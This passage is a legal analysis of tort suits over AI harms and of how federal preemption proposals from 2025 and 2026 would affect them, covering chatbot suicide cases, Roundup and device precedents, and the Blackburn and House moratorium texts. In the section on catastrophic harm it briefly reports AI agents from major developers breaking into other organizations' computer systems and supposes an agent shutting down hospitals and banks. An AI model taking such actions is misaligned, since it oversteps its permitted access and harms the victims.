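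The Section 230 defense is much stronger for AI systems that select or rank what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court applied it to bar claims that Facebook's algorithm had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, without considering whether the algorithm had caused any harm. Some judges now treat a platform's design separately from its users' posts. In February 2026 a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's claims that TikTok had built addictive features to keep children scrolling (Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026)).

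The First Amendment is the more serious obstacle for suits over chatbots. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that damages would violate users' right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, according to the Free Speech Center, but was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

Several commentators think she was plainly wrong. Goldman writes that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes her for leaving the question open. Goldman cites a ruling in Illinois that rejected claims over the allegedly addictive design of the game platform Roblox, partly because the First Amendment protects expression even when it is very engaging.

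The critics seem right that a chatbot's text is speech in the ordinary sense, since people read it to learn what it says. But this would not make every suit fail. The First Amendment permits liability for some harmful speech, such as fraud and defamation, and a claim about a missing age check does not depend on any particular sentence the chatbot wrote. Goldman argued in May 2025 that the government cannot require age checks online at all. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, so his position is now too broad, although the Court did not consider chatbots.

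FIRE, a free speech group that opposes the ruling, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The settlement ended the suit before a higher court could review Conway's reasoning. Other trial judges can follow that reasoning but do not have to.

### Which AI disputes reach a federal judge

Chatbot injury suits get a lot of attention but make up a small part of AI litigation. In *Visible to the Court* (2026), Yu, Hutson, and their colleagues searched a government database for federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in their first ten pages. After removing those in which AI was not central, they had 559 opinions from 2006 to 2026, most of which they sorted with the help of GPT-5.

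In 217 of the opinions, AI was only part of the legal process, such as when someone submitted a filing written by a chatbot. The other 342 included 135 on intellectual property and 86 on consumer protection. Only 38, or 11% of the 342, concerned negligence or other harmful conduct, and not all of those involved an injured person. In one, a company complained that another business had used its AI service without paying.

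The researchers compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. About 26% of the incidents involved safety failures and limitations of AI systems, a category with no clear equivalent among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for another 15%, but only 22 opinions dealt mainly with discrimination or fairness. Yu and Hutson conclude that existing law, more than the harm itself, determines which AI disputes courts resolve.

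They also found that procedural rules often ended cases before a judge considered the harm, though they did not count how many. One such rule is standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to show a concrete injury. Another obstacle is arbitration. Users who accepted terms of service that require it have to bring their claims to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In 2023, a man sued Microsoft, saying that its Bing chatbot had confused him with a convicted terrorist. A federal court put his case on hold for arbitration the next year. Arbitration is less of a threat to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are not suing over their own use of ChatGPT, and to minors, who can often cancel contracts they have made.

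These figures probably understate the role of injury suits. The researchers looked only at federal opinions, so they missed *Raine* and the other cases in California's state courts, as well as cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. The incident database relies on public reports, so it does not measure how common each kind of harm is.

### What lawsuits reveal

If a suit survives the first attempts to dismiss it, each side can usually demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This process, called discovery, can reveal facts that a company would not publish voluntarily.

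In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT while stalking her and would use it again to plan violence. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) asked the court for faster discovery. Within days, a judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). OpenAI says it suspended his account as soon as it learned of the situation, the day before she sued. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. OpenAI's internal records could show who is right, but a regulator with a small staff might never request them for a case with one stalking victim.

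*Garcia* shows how a settlement can stop this process. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had declined to release the chatbot in 2021 after employees warned that people might read too much into its words. Conway treated this allegation as support for the claim that Google knew the later product was defective. Goldman objects that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problem in the meantime, which the judge could not consider so early in the case. A trial would have produced evidence on whether they had, but because the case settled, the public may never find out.

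Courts can order the parties to keep documents confidential, so what the other side's lawyers learn in discovery often doesn't reach the public. Even this limited disclosure requires a lawsuit, so a company that wins dismissal on preemption grounds at the start can usually avoid handing over its records as well as paying damages.

### Why tort law is weak against catastrophic harm

Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospitals and banks across the country and causes $400 billion in losses. If its developer has $40 billion in assets and insurance, the victims will collect an average of ten cents on the dollar, even if they all win their lawsuits. Punitive damages would not help them, because the developer would have no money left to pay. The developer would also lose no more if the damage were ten times greater.

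Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose the release of a new model increases serious attacks on water systems from ten a year to fifteen. The model is responsible for a third of the attacks, but if nobody can identify which five, each victim can show only a one-in-three chance that the model caused theirs. Civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that their account is more likely than not to be true, so all fifteen could lose.

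Chat logs might identify the extra attacks if the attackers used a model on the developer's servers, but they would help less if the attackers had downloaded a model and run it themselves. Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken without proving which one had made it, and held each responsible according to its share of the market. That solution suits interchangeable pills better than AI models, which differ greatly in what they can do and what they refuse to do.

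The evidence should be better when a developer's own agent causes the damage. Nguyen and colleagues note that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems in 2026. The developer's records in such cases may show exactly what its system did, but the victims would still have to prove carelessness or a defect.

Tort law also generally applies too late. Yu and Hutson point out that a negligence claim requires actual harm, so a near-disaster usually gives nobody a right to damages. State officials are somewhat freer to act early. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' October complaints raise concerns about agents committing computer crimes, and that Iowa's includes a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

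## How the wording of a preemption clause decides whether lawsuits survive

Preemption clauses rarely mention lawsuits. They usually stop states from imposing a "requirement," a "standard" or a "law or regulation," and a jury's award of damages is not obviously any of these. If the Raines won, the judgment would only order OpenAI to pay money, but OpenAI would have a strong reason to change ChatGPT because other families could win in the same way. Courts therefore have to decide whether these terms also cover damages, and their answers have depended on which terms Congress chose.

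### Clauses that bar state "requirements"

Congress worded its preemption clause for cigarettes in two different ways, and *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992) shows how much the difference mattered. Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's suit alleged, among other things, that cigarette makers had failed to warn her adequately. A 1965 federal statute required a warning on every pack and barred states from requiring any other "statement" about smoking and health. In 1969 Congress replaced that clause with one barring any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes.

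Seven justices concluded that the 1965 wording only stopped officials from dictating particular statements, so it did not preempt damages suits. Four of the seven, joined on this point by two other justices, read the 1969 wording to preempt claims that the companies' later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, because a duty that a jury enforces with damages is still a requirement. Claims that the companies had lied or had broken express promises survived.

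In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court (2008) applied the same reading to medical devices. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery, and he needed an emergency bypass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before Medtronic sold it. The federal statute bars state requirements on a device's safety that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held, eight to one, that the approval imposed federal requirements and that the statute barred Riegel's negligence and strict liability claims because they would add state requirements. Writing for the Court, Justice Antonin Scalia defended this result by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

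Justice Ginsburg dissented. Like the Court in *Silkwood*, she found it hard to believe that Congress would remove all recourse to the courts without comment. The majority answered that the clause's text did just that. *Silkwood* therefore offers plaintiffs little protection once a court reads "requirement" to include verdicts. Riegel had no federal claim for damages either, which left him in much the same position as the Corcorans.

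Clauses of this kind still allow some suits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient could sue over a pacemaker part that had not gone through the detailed safety review that Riegel's catheter received. The part had reached the market because it resembled an older product. States can also award damages when a company breaks a state duty that matches a federal one, because such a duty adds nothing to federal law. The plaintiff in effect relies on the federal standard but can still get the state remedy.

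### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

The most recent major case on "requirements" is the Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. He sued in Missouri in 2019, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning. The EPA has repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, Roundup's longtime active ingredient, is unlikely to cause cancer, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer classifies it as a probable carcinogen.

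The federal pesticide statute lets states ban a pesticide but bars them from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides accepted that a tort duty to warn is a labeling requirement, but they disagreed about what federal law required.

Seven justices ruled for Monsanto. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA must decide whether a label contains every necessary warning before it registers a pesticide, and that the manufacturer must then use that label until the EPA approves or orders a change. Federal law therefore required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, while the Missouri jury had in effect required one. Durnell argued that state and federal law both required an adequate warning. The majority thought this comparison was far too general, because it would let every jury reconsider a decision the EPA had already made.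 Anyone with new evidence of danger could petition the EPA and challenge its response in court.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, saw the approved label as the EPA's opinion that the manufacturer had obeyed the law, not as law itself. The statute separately forbids selling a pesticide that lacks a necessary warning, and registration is no defense to that offense. Jackson noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label that did not warn that the product could leak, and later fined Monsanto for omitting that warning. If an approved label can break federal law, she reasoned, a state jury that finds the same defect adds no new requirement. She also pointed out that the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings without its prior approval at least six times.

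The leak example is a real problem for the majority, which did not discuss it. But the majority's fairness argument is strong, because it seems wrong to punish a company for using a label that regulators required. That argument is weaker if Monsanto could have added the warning itself, and the justices also disagreed about whether it could.

Commentators also disagree about how broadly *Durnell* applies. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) describes it as a narrow ruling on one provision of one statute, and notes that Roundup users can still sue on theories other than failure to warn. Those other theories matter for the roughly 65,000 suits pending in state courts, although failure to warn had been the most successful theory. Hjelmaas (2026), in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies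 to rely on the decision under any statute with a similar approval process and preemption clause. The majority listed other federal statutes with such clauses.

Hjelmaas seems right about statutes that closely resemble the pesticide law, but Congress has not yet passed one for AI or given any agency the job of approving a chatbot's design or warnings. If it did, and added a clause on "requirements," developers could use Monsanto's winning argument. A clause that barred all state requirements on AI, whether or not they differed from federal ones, would be worse for plaintiffs, because a developer would not need to point to any federal decision about its product.

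### Clauses that bar "a law or regulation"

Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat in 1995 and died when the propeller of its outboard motor struck her. Her husband sued the manufacturer, arguing that the motor should have had a propeller guard. The federal boat safety statute barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" that set a safety standard not identical to a federal one. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a unanimous Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

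The Court thought that "a law" suggested a separate enactment, which the common law is not. If "law" were broad enough to include judge-made rules, it would arguably include regulations too, and Congress would have had no reason to mention regulations separately. The statute's savings clause, which preserved "liability at common law," also suggested that the preemption clause did not cover common-law claims. The Court also thought it sensible to treat lawsuits differently from regulations, because lawsuits compensate injured people.

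The phrase might not have protected the suit without the savings clause. The Medicare Act overrides "any State law or regulation" on Medicare Advantage plans and does not preserve common-law liability. Judge Tunheim found that it preempted most of the state claims against UnitedHealth. A statute can also settle the matter by defining state law, as ERISA does when it includes court decisions.

Mercury Marine also argued that the Coast Guard's 1990 decision not to require propeller guards preempted the suit. The Coast Guard had studied the guards and decided against a requirement partly because it doubted that any one design would suit every boat. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had found too little evidence for a national rule, but had not decided that nobody should require guards. By the same reasoning, if a federal agency studied age checks for chatbots and decided not to require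 them, parents could still argue that a particular app needed them.

State statutes and regulations had less protection than lawsuits. The day after the boat safety statute became law in 1971, the Secretary of Transportation exempted all existing state laws from preemption until the Coast Guard issued its own rules. He assumed that the statute would otherwise preempt state safety standards before any federal ones existed, since a state standard could not be "identical" to a federal standard that nobody had written. The car safety statute in *Geier* avoided this problem by preempting a state standard only "whenever" a federal standard on the same aspect of performance was in effect. The same wording choice in an AI statute would determine whether state AI laws were preempted immediately or only as federal rules replaced them.

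### What a savings clause saves

The savings clause in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), an airbag case, was very similar to the one in the boat statute, yet the plaintiffs lost. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices read the clause as ruling out only the defense that a company must win because it followed the federal standard. In their view, the clause did not protect a suit that would defeat that standard's purpose.

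Regulators had let carmakers choose among restraints partly because drivers in the 1970s had strongly resisted a device that in effect forced them to buckle their seat belts, and regulators feared a similar backlash if every car had to have airbags. They also introduced the restraint requirement gradually, beginning with 10% of 1987 cars. A state-law duty to install airbags would have undermined both decisions. The Court said a suit over missing antilock brakes would be different, because the federal brake standard was only a minimum.

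Suppose a federal agency's rules required companion chatbots to respond when a user mentions suicide, but let developers choose between ending the conversation and showing a hotline number. A chatbot shows a boy the number and keeps talking, and he later kills himself. His parents sue, arguing that the chatbot should have ended the conversation. If the agency allowed both responses to learn which worked better, *Geier* suggests that the suit would fail despite a savings clause.

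The suit would probably survive if the agency had merely thought that ending every such conversation wasn't worth the cost. In *Williamson v. Mazda*, a family sued over a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Regulators had allowed lap belts in such seats because they did not think requiring shoulder belts would be cost-effective. The Supreme Court (2011) let the suit proceed. It noted that many safety rules reflect a judgment about costs, and that if every such rule blocked lawsuits, regulators could hardly ever set a standard that was only a minimum.

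The government's lawyers supported preemption in *Geier* and opposed it in *Williamson*, and the Court gave their position some weight each time. A savings clause in an AI statute would therefore be somewhat weaker under an administration that wanted to protect developers from lawsuits.

The Supreme Court limited preemption in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The label warned of gangrene but not specifically about the injection method the clinic had used, which was riskier than a drip. A Vermont jury set her damages at $7.4 million. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the FDA had approved the label and that a jury could not second-guess it.

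Six justices disagreed. An FDA regulation let manufacturers strengthen a warning before getting approval, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court said it would find compliance with both impossible only if there were "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning, and Wyeth had none. The Court gave little weight to the FDA's 2006 declaration that suits like Levine's threatened its work, partly because the agency had reversed its earlier position without giving a reasoned explanation or asking for public comment.

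*Wyeth* differs from *Durnell* in two important ways. Congress never wrote an express preemption clause for prescription drugs, and a brand-name manufacturer can add a warning on its own. A generic manufacturer can't, because federal law requires its label to match the brand-name label. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that this requirement preempted a failure-to-warn suit against a generic manufacturer, so a patient's claim can depend on which version the pharmacy dispensed. An AI developer usually has more control over its product than either kind of drug company. Unless federal law froze a model's design after approval, the developer could rarely show that it was unable to make its chatbot safer.

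In *Wyeth*, the Court also inferred from the absence of a federal remedy that Congress had relied on injured consumers' state claims. An early version of the 1938 drug statute would have let consumers sue for damages under federal law, but witnesses told Congress that this was unnecessary because consumers could already sue under state law. In *Pilot Life*, by contrast, the Court inferred from ERISA's list of federal remedies that Congress meant to exclude all others. Oddly, people harmed by AI might keep more of their state claims under a federal statute that offered no remedies than under one that offered a few weak ones, as long as neither expressly preempted lawsuits.

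A well-worded savings clause can protect lawsuits that a statute would otherwise preempt. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck hit his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued the broker that had arranged the shipment, alleging that it should not have hired a trucking company with a poor federal safety rating. The 1994 statute on motor carriers overrides state laws related to their prices, routes and services, but it preserves "the safety regulatory authority of a State with respect to motor vehicles." In May 2026, the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* that this exception saved his negligence claim.

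The broker accepted that common-law duties are part of a state's authority to regulate safety. Riegel and Durnell lost because of the same idea, but here it helped the plaintiff because the reference to regulation was in the savings clause. Congress could preserve many AI injury suits by similarly exempting state authority over the safety of AI products from preemption. Such an exemption would also preserve state safety statutes, which may be why supporters of a single national rule have preferred another phrase.

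### Laws that are "generally applicable"

Many AI preemption proposals exempt "generally applicable" laws. The phrase is supposed to mean laws that do not single out AI. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock, 2025) reports that experts agree on very little beyond that, and that Bullock's organization found no cases that do much to clarify how courts would apply the phrase to AI.

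A court would probably not consider California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) generally applicable, because it imposes duties specifically on AI companies. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It prohibits copying an artist's voice without permission by any technological means, but it passed in 2024 because AI had made such copying much more accurate. A court would probably exempt the law from preemption if it looked only at the text, but might not if it also considered the law's purpose. Bullock also raises the case of an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. He expects extensive litigation over such questions and expects courts to disagree on the answers.

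Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* points out that courts use the same phrase in religious freedom cases, where they ask whether a law singles out religious conduct. It gives the example of a state law that requires employers to audit automated hiring tools for racial or gender bias. The underlying ban on discrimination applies to every employer, but the duty to audit applies only to those that use the tools. A court could reasonably call the law general or specific, depending on whether it looked at the ban or the audit duty.

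The article's main objection is that AI companies tell legislators that AI needs no special rules because existing law covers it, but when injured people sue under that law, the companies argue that it does not apply. In the chatbot suits, developers have argued that products liability does not cover chatbots because they are services, and that developers owe no duty of care to users who turn to a chatbot for therapy.

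This argument shows that the exemption could save less than it seems to, but not that it would fail to save ordinary suits. Negligence and products liability are among the most general kinds of law, since they apply to carmakers and toy companies as well as to OpenAI. Just Security accepts that the exemption would cover them as long as states did not amend them to single out AI. With or without preemption, a court would have to decide under state law whether a chatbot is a product. If the court decided that it was not, the family would lose its products liability claim because of state law rather than preemption.

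Preemption would matter after such a loss. Today, if California's courts held that chatbots are not products, the state's legislature could pass a law declaring that they are. Under a federal statute that exempted only generally applicable laws from preemption, a developer would argue that the new law was preempted because it singled out AI. States could still change the rules for all software, but that would affect many companies that had nothing to do with the problem.

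The outcome is less clear if judges make the change themselves. Suppose a state supreme court extended *Tarasoff* and held that AI companies must warn people whom their users threaten. The court would say it was applying ordinary negligence law to new facts, while the companies would call the duty a new rule about AI. The court's description seems better, because courts have always developed negligence law by applying it to new industries. But a federal judge who already reads "requirement" to include tort duties might find the companies' description persuasive.

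An exemption for generally applicable laws would work in the opposite way from ERISA's savings clause, which preserves laws aimed at insurance. In *Pilot Life*, Dedeaux lost partly because he relied on general tort and contract principles. The exemption would preserve those principles but not laws aimed at AI.

### Four AI cases under each wording

Consider four ways in which AI might come before a state court.

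- Parents say that a defect in a chatbot's design caused their son's death.
- Other parents prove negligence by showing that a developer broke a state AI safety statute, such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots.
- A plaintiff relies on a state law like California's AB 316, which bars developers from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.
- A hospital sues a developer because a criminal used its model to break into the hospital's computers.

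In the table, a suit "survives" if federal law lets it continue, though the plaintiff may still lose under state law. The first column assumes a clause that bars state AI safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones, with no savings clause. The third column assumes the same clause as the second, plus federal rules that deliberately leave developers a choice of safeguards, as the airbag rule did for carmakers.

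| Case | Bars "requirements" | Bars "a law or regulation," saves common-law liability | Same clause, with a deliberate federal choice | Bars AI laws, saves "generally applicable" ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Fails if federal rules or approval cover the design; otherwise uncertain | Survives | Fails if the parents demand a safeguard that regulators deliberately made optional | Survives |
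| Breach of a state AI safety statute | Fails unless the statute matches a federal duty | Statute falls; ordinary negligence survives | Statute falls; ordinary negligence may conflict with the federal choice | Statute falls; ordinary negligence survives |
| Ban on the autonomy defense | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Probably falls, but uncertain |
| Criminal misuse | Same as defective design | Survives | Same as defective design | Survives, unless a separate clause protects developers from liability for others' crimes |

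If federal law has no rules on chatbot design, the developer in the design suit would argue that any state duty is "in addition to" federal law under the first wording. The parents would cite *Lohr* to argue that a state duty can't conflict with a decision no agency has made. The developer's argument fits the clause's words better, but *Lohr* depended partly on FDA regulations and the specific wording of the device statute, so it is hard to predict which side would win.

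Parents who could no longer use a safety statute would find it harder to prove that a company was careless. Without SB 243, for example, they would need experts to persuade a jury that a careful company would have had a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They might still succeed, since the need for such a procedure is fairly obvious. A statute would help them much more with technical duties, such as how to test a frontier model before release.

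A ban on the autonomy defense, such as AB 316, is difficult to classify because it does not regulate how developers build anything. Under the first two wordings, a state could argue that the ban is a rule about what defendants may argue in court, not a safety requirement or a law that sets a safety standard. The ban would not help the plaintiff, though, if the clause preempted the underlying suit. Under the last wording, the developer has the better argument, because AB 316 applies only to defendants that developed, modified or used AI. The state's best reply would be that AB 316 treats AI like any other tool, since a company usually cannot escape liability by blaming its own machine. Losing the ban would probably hurt plaintiffs less than losing a safety statute, because AB 316 leaves developers their other defenses. But some mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study blamed the AI itself,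 so lawyers would have reason to try the defense.

The hospital's suit resembles the design suit, because the hospital would argue that the developer should have built stronger safeguards against misuse. State law has long held manufacturers responsible for some defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely. But the White House's March 2026 framework, as Just Security notes, would stop states from penalizing developers for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." Damages might not count as a penalty, because their purpose is to compensate the hospital. A court that followed *Cipollone*, however, might find that damages also control what companies do. On that broader reading, the provision could also defeat the Tumbler Ridge suits, which concern a user's crime. It probably would not defeat *Raine*, because suicide is not a crime and Adam Raine was not, in any ordinary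 sense, a third party to his own family's claim.

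## What the federal AI proposals of 2025 and 2026 would displace and supply

Most supporters of a single national AI rule object to state regulations, and few openly ask Congress to end ordinary injury lawsuits. But several of their proposals would affect those lawsuits, some unintentionally.

### The case for one national rule

Thierer (2025) made a full case for preemption in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country. A company selling nationwide could face dozens of definitions of "high risk" AI, and states do not agree on what counts as artificial intelligence.

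He also argued that one or two large states can end up setting policy for the whole country. If California passes the strictest rule and developers find it easier to follow that rule everywhere, people in Ohio get a policy they had no vote on. He thinks complicated rules hurt small firms most, because they cannot afford the lawyers and paperwork that a large company can. He also thinks the United States is in a technological race with China, and that state officials lack both the expertise and the classified intelligence to judge the risks of frontier models.

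Some Democratic governors shared these worries. Colorado's Jared Polis called on Congress to preempt laws like the one his state had passed, and Connecticut's Ned Lamont complained of "a patchwork quilt of regulations." Lamont has since signed a broad AI law over the objections of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for tech companies.

The number of state AI bills introduced makes the problem look bigger than it is, because few become law. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions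 about how much state laws slow adoption.

Thierer's first two arguments are also in some tension. If every developer follows California's rule everywhere, companies have one rule in practice, and the complaint is that California chose it. If developers instead build different products for different states, they do bear the cost of variation, but California isn't setting the rules for products in Ohio.

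Some state AI laws burden small firms more than others. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, applies to startups and frontier developers alike. But California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models, use revenue as part of their definition of the "large" developers they regulate.

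National security seems the best of the four arguments, at least for frontier models. If the relevant evidence is secret, a state agency cannot easily judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. But a jury does not need classified information to decide whether a companion chatbot should have checked a boy's age.

Thierer wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state requirements for bias audits, while states continued to police harmful uses of AI after the fact under generally applicable laws. He also suggested that Congress might add "tailored liability rules" of its own. He did not ask Congress to stop the jury in the boy's case, so someone could accept his whole argument and still want the boy's parents to keep their claim.

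### Four bills, five questions

Whether a federal bill would leave injured people worse off depends on which state laws it displaces, whether common-law claims survive, what federal duties it creates, who can sue to enforce them, and when the preemption ends. The table compares the four most specific proposals on these points.

| | House moratorium (May 2025) | Blackburn draft (March 2026) | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
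|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "regulating" AI | Laws that conflict with certain provisions | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
| Common-law claims | Uncertain | Kept | Kept | Not mentioned, but generally applicable laws stay |
| Federal duties | None | Duty of care, product liability, audits | Safety plans, incident reports, audits | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders |
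| Who can sue developers for harm or violations | Nobody under federal law | Injured people and officials | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general |
| End of preemption | After 10 years | None announced | After 3 years | None |
| Liability vacuum | Likely for some injuries, possible for many | No | Only for auditors' mistakes | Mainly for auditors' mistakes |

### The House moratorium and the 99–1 vote

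In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The bill contained no federal rules to replace them.

Some opponents thought this would have ended injury suits too. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, makes the most detailed argument. It claims that the provision would have blocked suits for wrongful death, fraud and medical misdiagnosis whenever an AI system was involved, including Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. The document probably does not represent the whole committee's view, since the chairman, Ted Cruz, had worked on a compromise version of the moratorium.

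The claim rests mainly on a list of exceptions in the bill. One exception spared laws that imposed no "substantive" requirement on AI, but the bill counted "civil liability" as a substantive requirement. Such a requirement in a generally applicable law could survive only if the state imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions." The document calls this an impossible test because AI usually replaces a person rather than another machine, and the bill defined AI so broadly that almost any software doing a similar job would also count as AI.

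That is an overstatement. Negligence law applies the same way to nearly everything, and a court could have compared a companion chatbot with an older video game that used prewritten dialogue. The document also says the Supreme Court "has made it clear" that regulating includes common law. But in *Sprietsma*, the Court read "a law or regulation" to exclude common-law suits.

But *Sprietsma* involved a savings clause that preserved common-law liability, and the moratorium had none. The House text listed civil liability among the requirements that needed an exception, which suggested that the moratorium covered it. The text also joined the exceptions with "and," so a developer could have argued that a state law had to meet all of them, including the one for laws whose main purpose is to help AI spread. No injury law has that purpose. Courts might have rejected this reading because it would have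 made the exception for general laws almost useless, but the parents in the chatbot case would have had to litigate the question before their son's case could reach a jury.

The moratorium would almost certainly have suspended California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and AB 316, on the autonomy defense, because both single out AI and impose or support civil liability. Of the proposals discussed here, the moratorium came closest to repeating what ERISA did to patients. Forty state attorneys general objected that the bill would wipe out state protections without proposing a regulatory scheme to replace them.

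Negotiators shortened the ban to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote showed that this particular text had become impossible to defend, but the margin somewhat overstates opposition to preemption itself. Senators who had supported a pause must have voted to remove the ban too, and Cruz was still negotiating over preemption more than a year later.

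### The executive order and the White House framework

After the defeat in Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order set up a task force at the Justice Department to fight state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of the money in a federal broadband program for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous."

The executive order cannot displace state tort law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only under authority that Congress has given them. An executive order mainly tells federal officials what to do. If OpenAI cited the order as a defense in *Raine*, it would still have to identify a federal law that conflicts with the family's claim, because the order does not supply one.

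The task force can make one argument without a new statute. The Supreme Court has long read the Constitution's Commerce Clause to forbid state laws whose burdens on interstate commerce clearly outweigh their local benefits. An unusual state rule on training data might be vulnerable to this argument. Ordinary negligence law is a poor target because it treats local and out-of-state companies alike and has an obvious local benefit, which is paying injured residents. The threat of losing broadband money could discourage legislatures from passing statutes like SB 243, but it gives judges no reason to dismiss a family's claim.

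On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework that asked it to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." Just Security points out that this phrase comes from Commerce Clause cases, but that the framework omits the other half of their test, which weighs a law's burden against its benefits. The framework would apply the same standard to state limits on using AI for anything that would be lawful without AI. Offering emotional support is lawful, for example, so a developer could argue that a state may not place special limits on chatbots that act like therapists.

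States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, they would also keep control over zoning for AI infrastructure and their own use of AI in areas such as policing and public education. They could not regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon." According to Just Security, the only duties the framework proposed for developers in return concerned child safety, such as age checks and limits on sexualized content.

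The most serious gap would come from the provision on third parties' unlawful conduct. Suppose a criminal overseas uses a model to imitate a man's daughter and persuades him to send $50,000. The man sues the developer, arguing that it should have blocked an obvious method of fraud. If damages count as "penalizing" the developer for a third party's unlawful conduct, his state claim fails. He could still sue the criminal, but he probably can't find them. The framework's proposals would give him no federal claim for his loss.

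A reasonable argument for some protection of this kind is that a company that makes a general-purpose tool cannot foresee or prevent every crime, and making it pay for all of them could keep useful tools off the market. Congress gave gun makers similar protection in 2005, but still allowed some suits, including those over knowing violations of gun-sales laws. The framework's short description has no comparable exception for a developer that knew about the danger and ignored it. A statute that followed the framework literally would create a liability vacuum for many victims of AI-assisted crime, unless courts decided that damages are not penalties. Most other injury claims would probably survive.

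### Blackburn's draft

Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act. In *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), her office contrasted it with "AI amnesty" and presented it as an answer to the patchwork of state laws.

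The draft would increase developers' exposure to lawsuits. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes federal claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty against developers whose systems cause physical, financial or reputational harm, or psychological anguish. Someone injured by a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to prove that a safer alternative existed. A business that substantially modified an AI product, or intentionally misused it, could be liable as if it had developed the product.

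Two other provisions address common obstacles to collecting damages. If a developer and a business using its product both contributed to an injury, the victim could collect the full award from either. Companies also could not rely on contract terms that waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would help users who clicked through long terms of service.

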